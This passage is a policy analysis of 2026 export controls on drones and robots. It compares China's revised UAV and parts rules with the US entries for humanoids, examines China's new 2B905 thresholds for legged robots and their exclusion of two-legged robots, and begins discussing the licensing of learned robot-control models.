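| Spraying tank | Missile-technology controls above 20 litres | Licence above 80 litres |

Registration is less demanding than licensing. Chen (2026) reports in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* that the exporter files the required information before each shipment and receives an export certificate. Guo says China had never used this procedure before, although its 2024 regulation allowed it.

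A ministry spokesperson said in a statement carried by Xinhua that some formerly advanced drones had become mass consumer goods. Guo's figures only partly support the change. Crop-spraying drones that carry 40 kg were once high-end but are now mid-range, and some models now carry 80 kg or more, which is a fair reason to raise the limit on tanks. But the endurance of mainstream commercial drones has risen by only 10–20% in about two years, while China raised the endurance at which an exporter needs a full licence from one hour to three. Even at 20% every two years, a 45-minute drone would take about fifteen years to reach three hours. Competition is a better explanation. Guo mentions foreign brands that are gaining market share with their governments' help, and cites both American relaxations.

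China tightened its rules for drone parts while loosening them for complete drones. Dong (2026), in *商务部等三部门*, reports new controls on brushless electric motors rated at 3 kW or more, carbon-fibre propellers, and know-how for flying drones in swarms. Guo adds electronic speed controllers, which regulate the motors, and know-how for autonomous navigation and obstacle avoidance. The notice also covers autopilots specially designed for drones, engines above 16 kW, and small jet engines with at least 400 newtons of thrust. Radios made for controlled drones need a licence if they transmit at an effective power of one watt or more, or if they let one station control more than ten aircraft.

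The Chinese notice is careful, but it probably has two digits swapped in one altitude threshold. It controls certain engines for flight above 15,420 metres and gives this as 50,000 feet, but 50,000 feet is 15,240 metres, the figure on the US list.

The revision also removed the 2024 ban on selling unlisted drones for military purposes. As Guo describes it, the general Export Control Law still requires exporters to get a licence if the goods may endanger national security or contribute to terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. That requirement is vaguer than the old ban when a seller knows that the customer is a foreign army.

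### What reached Russia and Ukraine

China's tighter rules did not stop sanctioned technology from reaching Russia. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Russia was getting nearly 90% of its sanctioned technology through China, up from 80% a year earlier. The figure comes from people familiar with unpublished data and covers much more than drones. Even so, it suggests that China was not seriously trying to keep military goods from Russia.

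Some of the engines under the November rule power the Geran, the Shahed-type attack drone that Russia assembles at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, thanked China for the new controls and said that Ukraine had given it details of the parts and their Chinese manufacturers. He also said that the rules still left out some critical components. Vivdych (2026) stresses in *Licensed, not banned* that the engines now need a licence, which China can grant. The ministry has promised to approve applications that meet its requirements.

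It is unclear how much of the engine control is new. Guo dates China's controls on high-power aircraft engines to 2023 and does not list engines among the parts added in 2026. If the Geran's piston engines were already controlled, Russia kept receiving them for three years even though exporters needed licences. In that case, either officials approved the sales or exporters misdescribed the engines, as the sellers of the Leningrad propeller mills did with their machines.

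Ukraine also depended on China, relying almost entirely on Chinese components for its military drones in 2022, according to Fulco's *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*. By October 2026 it had cut that dependence drastically, but some essential parts were still hard to replace in the quantities it needed and at a price it could afford. Hood's *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* describes a waiver of EU procurement rules that reflects the same problem. The waiver allowed Ukraine to buy Chinese drone components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026).

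The waiver is indirect evidence that parts from outside China were scarcer or more expensive. Ukraine has good reason to avoid a supplier that also equips Russia, so it probably would not have sought permission to buy Chinese parts if others were as cheap and easy to get. But China's controls are only one possible cause of the shortage. Wartime demand would have strained the supply of motors and batteries even without the controls, and Ukraine wanted its own suppliers anyway.

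### Which explanation fits?

Writers tend to blame the failure of drone controls on thresholds designed for missiles, weapons assembled from uncontrolled parts, or foreign availability. Each explanation is partly true, but they apply to different controls.

The missile thresholds explain why the MTCR did not cover small drones, but they do not explain much else. The threshold in 9A012 was designed for small drones and covered most commercial models, yet armies still had no difficulty getting them. BIS could have lowered the limit below 30 minutes to include FPV attack drones, but then it would have had to license racing drones too. An FPV drone has the same motors, frame and radio whether it carries a kilogram of explosive or a harmless load of the same weight.

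Assembly from parts explains more of what happened in Ukraine. A workshop can buy motors, speed controllers, propellers, batteries and a camera separately and assemble them in an afternoon, so a control on complete drones hardly affects it. It also chooses its own software, so it can leave out geofencing, the manufacturer's restriction on where a drone may fly.

China's new controls on parts address this problem, but its motor control is less than three weeks old and has no results yet. It also starts at 3 kW per motor, so a quadcopter with four controlled motors would have at least 12 kW, far more than a small attack drone needs. The engine controls are better targeted, because a long-range drone like the Geran needs a powerful engine and fewer firms make those. For the United States, controlling ordinary parts would have been pointless because, according to the president's tariff proclamation,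 US drone makers themselves depend heavily on foreign motors, speed controllers and batteries.

The availability of foreign drones best explains why the American controls failed. The United States did not dominate the drone market, so when it refused or delayed a sale, the customer could buy a Chinese drone instead. The estimate of 30 license applications a year suggests that the controls affected little of the trade.

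This explanation fits the Chinese case less well. China was the dominant supplier, and Ukraine has spent years replacing Chinese parts and still has not finished. If China had firmly refused to supply Russia, it could therefore have hurt Russia badly, at least for a while. Russia got its parts because China did not refuse firmly enough, whether by choice or through poor enforcement, and changing a threshold would not have fixed that.

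Foreign availability may also explain why both governments loosened their rules within ten weeks of each other. BIS argued that foreign drones, many of them Chinese, had made its controls useless. Guo then cited the American changes as a reason for China to relax its own rules. Each government could truthfully say that buyers had other suppliers, and each relaxation strengthened the other government's case.

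## How do existing control lists treat a humanoid robot?

The US control list has an entry for drones with criteria for flying time and range, but no equivalent entry for humanoid robots. None of its main robot entries mentions legs, walking or balance, although China now has an entry for legged robots, 2B905. The seller of an American humanoid has to work out whether the machine is legally a "robot", whether it has one of a few unusual properties, and whether it counts as a military vehicle.

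### Is a humanoid a "robot"?

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, a robot is a "manipulation mechanism" that meets four conditions:

- It is multifunctional.
- It can position or orient materials, parts, tools or special devices through variable movements in three dimensions.
- It has at least three servo-devices, which are motors that a controller can drive to a chosen position.
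- Its user can program it without altering any mechanical parts, either through a computer or by leading it through a motion that it then repeats.

A humanoid with working hands is multifunctional, and a single arm usually has more than three motors. The programming condition is less clear-cut. A research laboratory that writes its own software for a humanoid is programming it. But a maker could lock the software and let the owner only give instructions, such as to put a cup on a shelf, while a learned control model works out the movements. Lawyers could then argue about whether the owner had programmed the robot. BIS would probably decide that the owner had, since the instruction changes the robot's task and a computer carries it out.

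A humanoid without hands is harder to classify. One that only walks and films can do most of what reconnaissance requires, but it may not be a manipulation mechanism unless its camera counts as a "special device" that it positions.

The definition excludes warehouse stacker cranes and machines whose movements depend on fixed pins, cams or stops. It also excludes machines that a person can only operate manually or by remote control. Most humanoids balance by themselves even when someone is steering them, so this exclusion probably doesn't cover them. But a wheeled machine with two arms that a soldier steers by joystick to pick up a bomb is not a "robot" under this definition. It would become one if its maker added software that let it do the same job alone, and the maker could send that software after the machine was exported.

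### Explosives, radiation and high altitude

Entry 2B007 covers robots with any of three properties, along with the controllers and "end-effectors" (grippers, hands and tools) specially designed for them. In the August 2026 text in the eCFR, the three are:

- special design to meet national safety standards for places where munitions might explode (2B007.b);
- special design, or a rating, to withstand a total radiation dose above 5,000 grays without working any worse (2B007.c);
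- special design to operate above 30,000 metres (2B007.d).

A whole-body dose of about five grays usually kills a person, and airliners cruise at about 11,000 metres. Hardly any civilian buyers need any of these three properties, apart from nuclear operators who want robots for highly radioactive areas. The entry is therefore unlikely to burden ordinary trade. It is also unlikely to affect most military uses of a humanoid, because a robot can scout a building or carry supplies without any of the three.

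Entry 2B207 covers robots and end-effectors specially designed to meet safety standards, such as special electrical ratings, for handling high explosives, and the control units made for them. It overlaps with 2B007.b, but its purpose is to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which use high explosives to compress their cores. It exempts robots specially designed for non-nuclear industrial work, such as spray-painting cars.

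Some of these descriptions closely follow older machines. Another nuclear entry, 2B225, covers remote manipulators that reach through or over the wall of a hot cell, a shielded room for radioactive material, if the wall is at least 0.6 metres thick. A humanoid that walked into the room would do the same work without reaching through or over the wall, so only 2B007.c could apply to it, and only if it was hardened against radiation.

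Most of these entries depend on the phrase "specially designed". A whole robot meets that test if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the characteristic in the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a garage-door opener, whose coded signal could be used to set off explosives. The opener is not specially designed for that purpose because it lacks the range and advanced coding of equipment made for detonation. By the same reasoning, a warehouse humanoid that could pick up an artillery shell is not specially designed to handle munitions.

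Parts get further exemptions. A robot hand already in production for an ordinary humanoid generally does not become a controlled item when another firm fits the same hand to a robot for ammunition depots. This keeps common parts out of the licensing system, but the depot robot may then consist mostly of parts that anyone can export.

### The entry that Wassenaar deleted

Until 2017, the Wassenaar Arrangement's common list had another paragraph, 2B007.a, that described a modern humanoid much more closely. It covered robots capable of "full three-dimensional image processing" or full three-dimensional "scene analysis" in real time, if they used the results to generate or modify programs or numerical program data. The robot had to build a full 3D picture of its surroundings and change what it was doing as a result.

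The Wassenaar members agreed to delete the paragraph in December 2017, and the United States removed it from its own list on 24 October 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited "insufficient connection to military capabilities" and said the remaining paragraphs of 2B007 covered the robots that mattered for national security. It expected the removal to have minimal effect on the number of licence applications.

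BIS dropped the entry on 3D vision on the grounds that armies had little use for the technology, which was not the usual reason for dropping an entry. In the same rule, it removed know-how for machine-tool controllers because technology had advanced, a reason based on wide availability. The reason for dropping 3D vision could more easily stop being true, because a technology with no military use can acquire one, while widely available technology rarely becomes scarce again.

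The reason made sense for the robots of 2017, when armies mostly used ground robots that soldiers drove by remote control and 3D vision was mainly useful in factories, for example to pick loose parts out of a bin. The expected effect on licence applications suggests that few American exporters were seeking licences under the paragraph anyway. But the members could have foreseen the connection, because in 2015 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had held the final of a contest in which robots, many of them humanoid, opened doors and crossed rubble.

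The reason is much weaker now. A humanoid that crosses rubble or climbs an unfamiliar staircase without an operator has to perceive depth and adjust its steps. Those abilities would make it useful to soldiers in a damaged building, and reconnaissance is one of the two military uses China's commerce ministry gave for its new controls.

Restoring the old wording would still be a mistake. It would cover warehouse arms that sort parcels and many other machines that use 3D vision for routine civilian work, yet it might miss some of the most capable humanoids. The wording fits a robot that maps a room with lidar and plans a path through it. But a robot whose learned control model turns ordinary camera images directly into movements may never build a full 3D picture, and it is arguable whether a stream of joint commands counts as a new "program". A maker could then avoid the control by choosing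 different software, even if both robots did the same job equally well.

The deletion of 2B007.a had a practical effect on American makers. Entry 2B007 carries a national-security control that requires a licence for exports to China but not to most Wassenaar members. If 2B007.a were still on the list, a US firm would probably need a licence to sell many of today's humanoids to a Chinese warehouse company. Keeping it would not have affected Chinese makers, because China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

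### What 2B997 requires

The United States still has a weaker entry for robots that react to their surroundings. Entry 2B997 covers any robot outside 2B007 and 2B207 that can use real-time feedback from one or more sensors to generate or modify programs or numerical program data. Its wording resembles the deleted paragraph's but is broader, because the feedback can come from any type of sensor. A robot that detects a box slipping and tightens its grip could qualify even without a camera.

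"Real-time" means the computer responds within a guaranteed time, however busy it is. A humanoid's balance system normally has to work this way, because a late correction can end in a fall. It is again unclear how BIS would interpret "program". If BIS counts newly generated movements as program data, 2B997 covers almost every humanoid on sale. If BIS requires the robot to rewrite its stored instructions, a robot with a fixed neural network might fall outside the entry and into EAR99, the class for unlisted items. The broad reading is more likely, since the entry would otherwise cover very few robots.

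Entry 2B997 controls robots only for anti-terrorism reasons, so they should need a licence only for the few destinations, such as Russia and Iran, where short-endurance drones also need one. An American maker can therefore sell a 2B997 humanoid to a civilian buyer in Germany, Kenya or China without a licence, although it must still check the rules on military buyers. A companion entry, 2D991, applies the same control to software specially designed for these robots.

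Whether a humanoid falls under 2B997 or EAR99 makes little practical difference, because embargoes and sanctions already restrict most trade with the countries on the anti-terrorism list. The 2B997 entry is useful mainly because BIS could later attach a stricter control to it without defining a new kind of machine.

### Bombs, guns and legged vehicles

A note in the Commerce list directs sellers of military robots to two places besides 2B007: Category VII of the Munitions List, which covers military ground vehicles, and 0A606, the Commerce Department's own entry for less sensitive military vehicles.

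A legged robot can count as a ground vehicle under Category VII. The State Department revised a note to that category in a January 2025 rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). Under the new note, a ground vehicle can be wheeled, tracked or "multi-pedal", and it can be controlled manually or remotely or run autonomously. The department explained that exporters must assess unmanned ground vehicles under Category VII even though some may be called "robots". It described the change as a clarification that did not alter the scope of the controls. It kept the note in the final rule, which was published that August under the same title and took effect on 15 September 2025.

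The Munitions List suits humanoids better than the Commerce Department's definition of a robot in one respect. If a software update makes a remote-controlled machine autonomous, the machine may become a "robot" under the Commerce definition, but the update does not affect whether it is a vehicle under Category VII of the Munitions List.

The note doesn't settle whether a humanoid is a vehicle. "Multi-pedal" presumably includes two legs, and a humanoid that carries ammunition across a field is doing a vehicle's job, but one that repairs radios at a bench is not. The answer matters most for an unarmed military humanoid, since 0A606 also applies to vehicles.

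*The United States Munitions List*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, classifies a gun above .50 calibre with the ground vehicle it is integrated into. That works for a machine with a mounted cannon, but a humanoid with good hands could pick up a rifle made for a person, with no modification to either, so an inspector would find no weapon on the robot at export.

Bomb-disposal equipment is split between the two lists. Category IV of the Munitions List covers equipment specially designed to handle, detect, monitor or detonate bombs, mines and improvised explosive devices, and it expressly includes specially designed robots, their controllers and their end-effectors. In 2025 a commenter on the January rule asked the Department of State to add a note stating that remotely operated vehicles and "disruptors" for disposing of improvised bombs belong on the Commerce list, in entry 1A006. The department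 declined, but it agreed that some of this equipment falls outside Category IV and gave the example of a disruptor that disables a bomb with a high-speed jet of water.

A humanoid specially designed to pick up improvised bombs would count as a munition, but an ordinary humanoid whose owner trained it for that task would not, and its seller might never learn of the training.

The same 2025 rules added a control on exoskeletons, close relatives of humanoids that a person wears for support or extra strength. The new entry covers exoskeletons being developed with Pentagon funding under contracts dated after 20 January 2026. It excludes those already in production and those that the contract identifies as for both civil and military use. An exporter can determine whether the entry applies by reading the contract, without measuring anything. The weakness is that the entry doesn't cover a privately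 funded exoskeleton with identical motors.

### Taking Digit through the lists

Digit, made by the US company Agility Robotics, is a two-legged, two-armed robot that moves plastic bins in warehouses. Its published dimensions and payload do not affect its classification, because no robot entry on the US control list has a threshold for size, weight or payload.

An exporter begins with the Munitions List, because the Commerce list leaves out items that another department controls exclusively. The table compares the ordinary Digit with a hypothetical version that has sealed joints, a cold-weather battery, a military radio and fittings for army equipment, but no weapon.

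| Entry | Ordinary Digit | Imaginary army version |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions List, Category IV (bombs and missiles) | No | Only if designed to handle them |
| Munitions List, Category VII (ground vehicles) | No | Probably not while unarmed |
| 0A606 (other military vehicles) | No | Probably, if it counts as a vehicle |
| 2B007 (explosives, radiation, altitude) | No | Only with one of those properties |
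| 2B207 (high explosives) | No | Only if designed to handle them |
| 2B997 (sensor feedback) | Probably | Only if no stricter entry applies |
| EAR99 (everything else) | If 2B997 does not apply | Unlikely |

The ordinary Digit is fairly easy to classify. Agility designed it for warehouses, so the military entries do not apply, and it has none of the unusual properties in 2B007 or 2B207. It meets the definition of a robot if setting up its tasks counts as programming, which it probably does. It uses sensors to walk and to find bins, so 2B997 probably applies. The exporter would also have to check whether any of its cameras, navigation sensors or electronics triggered a stricter entry, as a thermal camera can for a drone.

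How the army version is classified depends on why the maker chose each feature. Mining companies also want sealed joints and batteries that work in the cold, so those features do not make a robot military. The radio and the fittings are better evidence of a military design, because a warehouse robot doesn't need them. Because of these two features, BIS would probably expect the maker to review the robot against the military entries, as it expects drone makers to do. If the robot did fall under 0A606, its maker would need a licence to export it to almost every country.

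If the maker then built in a machine gun, the robot would probably move to Category VII and the State Department would take over the licensing. If the maker designed the robot to meet the safety standards for army ammunition stores, 2B007.b could apply. A maker unsure which department was responsible could ask the State Department for a ruling.

These rules would classify most humanoids on sale today consistently, so they do reasonably well on the first half of the classification test. They do badly on the second half, which is whether the classification reflects military usefulness. An army could buy ordinary Digits, add its own radios and train them to patrol a base. These robots might do the job almost as well as the special version, but they would have been classified as 2B997 at export. Because the lists distinguish the two machines by their design history, a buyer who knows this can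 order the civilian one.

### Could governments add a humanoid entry?

Neither of the State Department's 2025 rules proposed an entry for humanoids, and the Commerce list still had none among its robot entries in August 2026. Britain, Japan and every EU member except Cyprus take part in Wassenaar, so they also agreed to the 2017 deletion. Wassenaar members negotiate in private, so one could propose a humanoid entry without the public knowing.

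The United States could act without waiting for Wassenaar. BIS can use a holding entry, 0B521, for goods that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that it wants to control for foreign-policy reasons. The entry covers only goods that appear nowhere else on the list, so BIS might have to amend 2B997 instead. The State Department can similarly place an unlisted article in Category XXI of the Munitions List until it amends the proper category.

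Entry 2B910, which covers certain metal 3D printers, offers another model. It requires a licence for exports to every country, but exporters can use an exception for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. A group of allies could control humanoids the same way without Russia's consent, though they would still have to decide which humanoids to include.

The State Department faced a similar choice over large underwater drones in 2025. It added to its control list uncrewed, untethered vessels with a gross weight above 3,000 pounds (about 1,360 kg) that are designed to operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. Commenters objected that oceanographers and oil companies use some of these vessels. The department kept the control because it judged that a buyer could easily turn such a vessel into a weapon after the sale. But it added a licence exemption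 for some activities because it accepted that some of the vessels are well suited to research and commercial work.

This shows that the US government is willing to put a civilian robot on its strictest list if it is worried enough about what a buyer might do with it. The weight threshold was sensible because it reflected the smallest vessel that could carry significant weapons, such as torpedoes or naval mines. An equivalent threshold for humanoids would be much harder to find. A rifle weighs only about 4 kg, so a weight limit low enough to restrict every robot that could carry one would cover nearly the whole market.

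The same rule also listed underwater drones that can scuttle or destroy themselves to prevent recovery, whatever their weight. The department could find no compelling commercial purpose for that feature. A humanoid entry based on features such as a self-destruct device or a built-in weapon mount would be easy to justify and would barely affect civilian makers. But it would not cover ordinary humanoids that an army could buy and adapt.

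## Which robots does China's 2026 licensing rule cover?

China's entry for legged robots, 2B905, probably covers many large robot dogs. It leaves out almost all humanoids, because a note excludes most robots with one or two legs. The entry classifies whole robots mainly by measurable performance, whereas the US entries depend heavily on what the designer intended. The Ministry of Commerce and the customs administration set it out in Announcement No. 63, which takes effect on 29 December.

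### Seven thresholds

The Chinese text of Announcement No. 63 defines a legged robot as a mobile robot that uses one or more legs to move. It gives one set of thresholds for robots that walk on feet and another for wheel-legged robots, which typically have a wheel at the end of each leg.

| Property | Legged robot | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight at rated load | 80 kg or more with battery, or 65 kg or more without | Same |
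| Stable operation in heat or cold | At 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Radio set (电台) or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest obstacle it can climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

A robot that meets any one of the seven thresholds needs a licence. The entry covers both a 15 kg robot dog that can jump 60 cm and a 90 kg one built for coal mines. It is hard to design around, because a maker who caps a robot's speed at 19 km/h must still keep it below the other six thresholds.

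Some of the thresholds are quite low. A 30 cm obstacle, for example, is lower than two ordinary stairs. Yi Yuqin (2026) points out in *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？* that customers in electricity, mining, oil and gas, and firefighting want robots that carry more, run longer and survive extreme conditions. The thresholds therefore overlap with the features that makers of industrial robot dogs advertise, and the entry separates industrial robots from toys better than it separates military robots from civilian ones. An infantry squad could look around a corner with a small robot dog that meets none of the thresholds.

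The thresholds also fit reconnaissance better than bomb disposal, the two military uses the ministry named. Speed, range, climbing and long-distance communication all help with reconnaissance. Bomb disposal also requires an arm or a hand, and none of the seven thresholds covers either. Tian Feng, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by the *STAR Market Daily* (2026) in *机器人出口新规发布*, said the controls mainly target the part of the robot that moves it around.

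### The two-legged exclusion

The definition of a legged robot requires only one leg, so it includes humanoids. A note excludes robots with one or two legs from the entry, unless they can be joined together to make a controlled robot. A humanoid that weighs 90 kg and runs at 25 km/h would exceed two thresholds, but its maker would not need an export licence for it under 2B905.a, the part of the entry that covers whole robots.

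The condition about joining is presumably there to stop exporters from shipping a robot dog as a pair of two-legged robots. The note doesn't define how easy the joining has to be. Two halves that click together clearly qualify, but two that need a week of welding and new software may not. The note also covers legged robots that can be separated into controlled ones.

Many headlines described the rule incorrectly. Slashdot's *China Curbs Some Humanoid Robot Exports Over Security Concerns* (2026) repeated a Bloomberg headline. Stenlund's Swedish headline, *Kina stoppar export av stora humanoida robotar* (2026), said that China was stopping exports of large humanoids, although the article explained that exporters would have to apply for permission. TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) and Stan's *China will require licences to export advanced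 legged robots from December* (2026) described the rule's exclusion correctly.

The headlines are partly right if "humanoid robot exports" includes more than the machines. The exclusion for two-legged robots does not extend to the announcement's software and know-how entries, 2D905 and 2E905, which apply to all types of legged robots. A Chinese company might therefore export a finished humanoid without a licence but need one to teach a foreign partner how to design its hands.

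The Associated Press's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) attributes the exemption to humanoids' limited potential for military use. That is plausible for now, since four legs are steadier than two on rough ground. But the ministry has not given this reason, and there is also a commercial reason. Unitree, the largest Chinese maker of robot dogs, earned 868 million yuan from humanoids in 2025 and 698 million from four-legged robots, according to Yi. A licence requirement for humanoids would have burdened the faster-growing business.

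### Three Unitree robots

Unitree sells a two-legged humanoid called the H2, a large industrial robot dog called the B2, and a wheeled version of the B2 called the B2-W.

The H2 has two legs and is not designed to join up with another robot, so it falls outside 2B905.a whatever its weight or speed. Unitree's smaller R1 humanoid also falls outside the rule because it has two legs. Modern Robotics' *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) attributed this instead to the R1's weight, which is well under the limit, but an equally light robot dog would need a licence if it met any of the other thresholds.

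The B2 has four legs, so coverage depends on its specifications, and it probably needs a licence. Lü Qian (2026), in *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱*, judged from the published figures that the controls are highly relevant to it. Morgan Stanley also thought the B2 and the A2, a newer industrial model, might meet some of the thresholds. Lü added that whether any product is covered depends on its actual configuration, its rated load and the authorities' decision.

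The B2-W is less certain to be covered because the thresholds are higher for wheeled robots. A hypothetical 60 kg robot dog that runs at 22 km/h, travels 18 km on a charge, jumps 70 cm and climbs 35 cm would exceed four thresholds if it had feet but none if it had wheels. However, wheels tend to make a robot faster on flat ground and extend its range, so a wheeled version of a powerful robot dog could easily exceed the higher thresholds too. Yi names the B2-W and the Lynx series from Deep Robotics, another Chinese maker, as products to watch, but does not say that either meets a threshold.

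If a buyer wants a robot to patrol a damaged building, the Chinese maker probably needs a licence to export a B2 but can export an H2 without one, even if only the H2 could open the doors.

### Where the wording is unclear

The 80 kg threshold applies to the "total weight of the equipment at rated load" (额定负载下设备总重). A 50 kg robot dog rated to carry 30 kg reaches it if the load counts as part of the total, but is 30 kg short if only the robot counts. English-language accounts, including those from Associated Press and Stan, omit "at rated load", so their readers would assume that only the robot counts.

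The communications threshold is also unclear. *电台* usually means a radio station or a two-way radio set, but Stan translates it as "radio links", which could include Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. On that reading, nearly every robot dog on sale would need a licence and the other six thresholds would hardly matter. The ministry probably meant dedicated radio sets of the kind that soldiers and rescue teams carry. Even then, it is unclear whether the rule covers the data radios that industrial robots can use to reach an operator beyond Wi-Fi range, because their Chinese name, *数传电台*, contains the same word. The ministry could settle this by specifying a transmitting power, as it did in its drone rules.

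A humanoid torso on a base that simply rolls is not a legged robot under the announcement's definition, because it does not use legs to move. Some designs instead put the wheels under a folding column with joints like a knee and a hip. A customs officer could consider this column a leg even if the maker calls it a lifting mechanism, but the robot would then have only one leg, so the exclusion would probably apply. A robot with two legs ending in wheels should also count as two-legged, although the note does not mention wheels. A humanoid upper body mounted on four wheeled legs would fall under the entry if it met a threshold.

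The announcement does not specify how to measure any of the seven properties. A robot's range depends on its speed, its load, the ground and the age of its battery, and its top speed may depend on a software setting. Without test conditions like those in the drone and machine-tool entries, two honest laboratories could test the same robot dog and find ranges of 13 km and 17 km, one on each side of the threshold. The ministry could fix this with a page of technical notes, preferably before the first disputed shipment.

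### Declaring the near misses

Exporters must use the remarks field of the customs declaration to declare uncontrolled robots that come close to a threshold. Exporters of controlled robots use the same field to mark them as dual-use items and give the control number. If customs officers doubt either kind of entry, they must question it and hold the goods while they do. The announcement sets no time limit for this.

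A maker exporting a robot dog with a top speed of 19 km/h and no other property near a threshold would declare it as uncontrolled and enter the speed. If the maker's own website advertised 21 km/h, an officer would have a good reason to stop the shipment. The written declaration would also make it easier to prove later that the maker had lied.

The rule does not define "close", whereas the US machine-tool entry gives an exact margin for near misses. A speed of 19 km/h is clearly close to 20, but 15 km/h is arguable. A cautious exporter will declare more than necessary, since providing a few extra numbers is less trouble than having a shipment held.

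Officers can weigh a robot at the port, but they cannot easily measure how far it walks or test it at −30°C. For those figures, they will probably rely on the maker's test report, much as Japanese officials relied on the seller's description of the Leningrad propeller mills.

The duty may also apply to humanoids. An 85 kg two-legged robot is not a controlled item, but its weight is close to the values for controlled ones. If customs interprets the duty this way, the government will collect detailed figures on the larger humanoids leaving China, which would be useful if it later decided to control them.

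### Why did China do it?

In a published answer to questions about the measure, a ministry spokesperson said that the controls protect national security, fulfil international duties such as non-proliferation and follow common international practice. Before the announcement, China had told the governments with which it has export control dialogues about the measure. The spokesperson also promised that the ministry would approve applications that meet the rules, which distinguishes the measure from a ban. However, the promise commits the ministry to little, because the ministry decides whether an application meets the rules.

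Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, accepts the security explanation. She told the Associated Press that China wants to limit the transfer of sensitive dual-use technologies to foreign militaries. The thresholds for satellite communication and extreme temperatures support her view, since robots that meet them are suited to working far from a base.

Security doesn't easily explain why the know-how for humanoid hands needs a licence while a humanoid with those hands does not. A foreign army could use the finished robot immediately, while a foreign manufacturer would gain more from the know-how. The *STAR Market Daily* describes the measure partly as a way to prevent the disorderly outflow of advanced technology while allowing normal civilian trade. The timing also fits that aim. Yi notes that Unitree and two other robot makers, AgiBot and LimX Dynamics, have begun expanding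 abroad through open developer platforms, software licensing and joint research, all of which can give foreign firms technology as well as products.

A third possible motive is bargaining with Washington. On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, restricted foreign-made advanced robots. *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots* (Ford, 2026) described this as an import ban on humanoid and four-legged robots. According to Yi, it stops new models from getting the authorisation they need but still allows conditional approvals. Unitree told investors in August that its main models already had authorisation and could stay on sale (Yicai, 2026, *宇树科技回应机器人销售禁令*).

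China's commerce ministry said the American move "severely damages" economic relations and threatened countermeasures (The News International, *China threatens retaliation against US humanoid robot ban*, 2026). *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that China's possible leverage included rare earths and Tesla's and Nvidia's access to the Chinese market. China announced its own robot licensing rule four months later.

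The sequence of events suggests that China may have wanted leverage over the United States, but controls on whole robots would provide little. The United States had already decided to keep out most new Chinese models, so it would lose little if China refused to sell them. The announcement also applies to every destination and exempts humanoids, which were at the centre of the July dispute. The controls on know-how and on integrated joints, in entry 2B905.b, could hurt American robot makers more, and Modern Robotics suggests that they may affect the supply chain for Tesla's Optimus humanoid.

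The rule also came soon after other additions to the Chinese control list. On 19 October, the day of the drone revision, the ministry announced controls on tunnelling machines and adjusted those on dredgers, according to headlines in National Business Daily. Officials may have been working through a list of industries in which Chinese firms are strong and reached robots next. Security is a reasonable explanation for the controls on robot dogs, and a wish to keep know-how in China best explains why the software and technology entries extend to humanoids. The evidence that China wanted the rule for bargaining is mostly its timing.

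### Makers and investors

Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2% on 1 December and closed 8.04% lower. The company told Blue Whale News that it was still assessing the effect of the export controls and would make an announcement if the effect was material (*部分腿式机器人实施出口管制*, 2026). Investors had reason to worry, because sales outside mainland China brought in 732 million yuan in 2025, or 43.65% of Unitree's main business revenue.

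Much less of that revenue is likely to need a licence. Morgan Stanley estimates that industrial robot dogs will provide about 10% of Unitree's revenue in 2026, and that figure includes sales within China. The research firm Counterpoint found that entertainment, research and education accounted for more than 70% of the robot dogs Unitree shipped in the first half of the year. Some of these could still meet a threshold, but most are probably too small. The fall looks too large to be explained by the rule's direct effect, unless investors expected the ministry to refuse many licences or to add humanoids later. Other robot shares fell the same day, which suggests that general nervousness about the industry played a part.

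UBTech, which specialises in humanoids, said it understands the policy to have no direct effect on its business or products as a whole. That is a sensible reading of the hardware entry, but any software or know-how UBTech shares abroad needs to be checked separately.

The rule matters more to companies that sell industrial robot dogs. Deep Robotics earned over half of its 2025 revenue from 681 robots in its X series, sold at an average price of 287,500 yuan. Its revenue from outside mainland China grew about 500% that year and made up 18% of the total. Zhiyuan Kutuo led the market for industrial robot dogs in the first half of 2026 and delivered about 40% of its robots abroad.

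The main problem for these firms will probably be delay. An application is free, according to a guide Beijing officials published on 2 December, but the ministry usually takes 45 working days, or about nine weeks. A power company that wants ten inspection robots by a fixed date may not wait that long, and it will also want to know whether spare parts will arrive on time. Yi expects established companies to handle the extra work more easily than start-ups that rely on foreign distributors, since a start-up may not know who the final customer is until after the robots have left China.

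## Can the learned models that control robots be licensed?

China's exemption for two-legged robots does not cover its new entries for software and know-how, so those entries may apply to the learned models that control humanoids. Such a model is a file of a few gigabytes. A government can require a company to get a licence before sending the file abroad, but it must first define which files need one. It can do little to control a file that anyone can already download.

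### How developers build a robot model

The US chipmaker NVIDIA released GR00T N1 in March 2025 and has since released newer versions. The model is a useful example because it was made for humanoids and NVIDIA disclosed its size and training data. It has 2.2 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

Developers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on huge numbers of web images and captions until it can answer questions about a picture. In GR00T N1, this part has 1.34 billion of the model's parameters. At this stage it can label a cup in a photograph but cannot move a robot's arm towards one.

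The developers then attach a second network that produces movements and train the combination on recordings of robots at work. Each recording pairs camera images and an instruction with the movement that followed. Recordings from real humanoids are scarce because a person usually has to steer the robot through every task. NVIDIA had only 88 hours from its own humanoids, so it added videos of people, recordings from other robots and 780,000 simulated runs.

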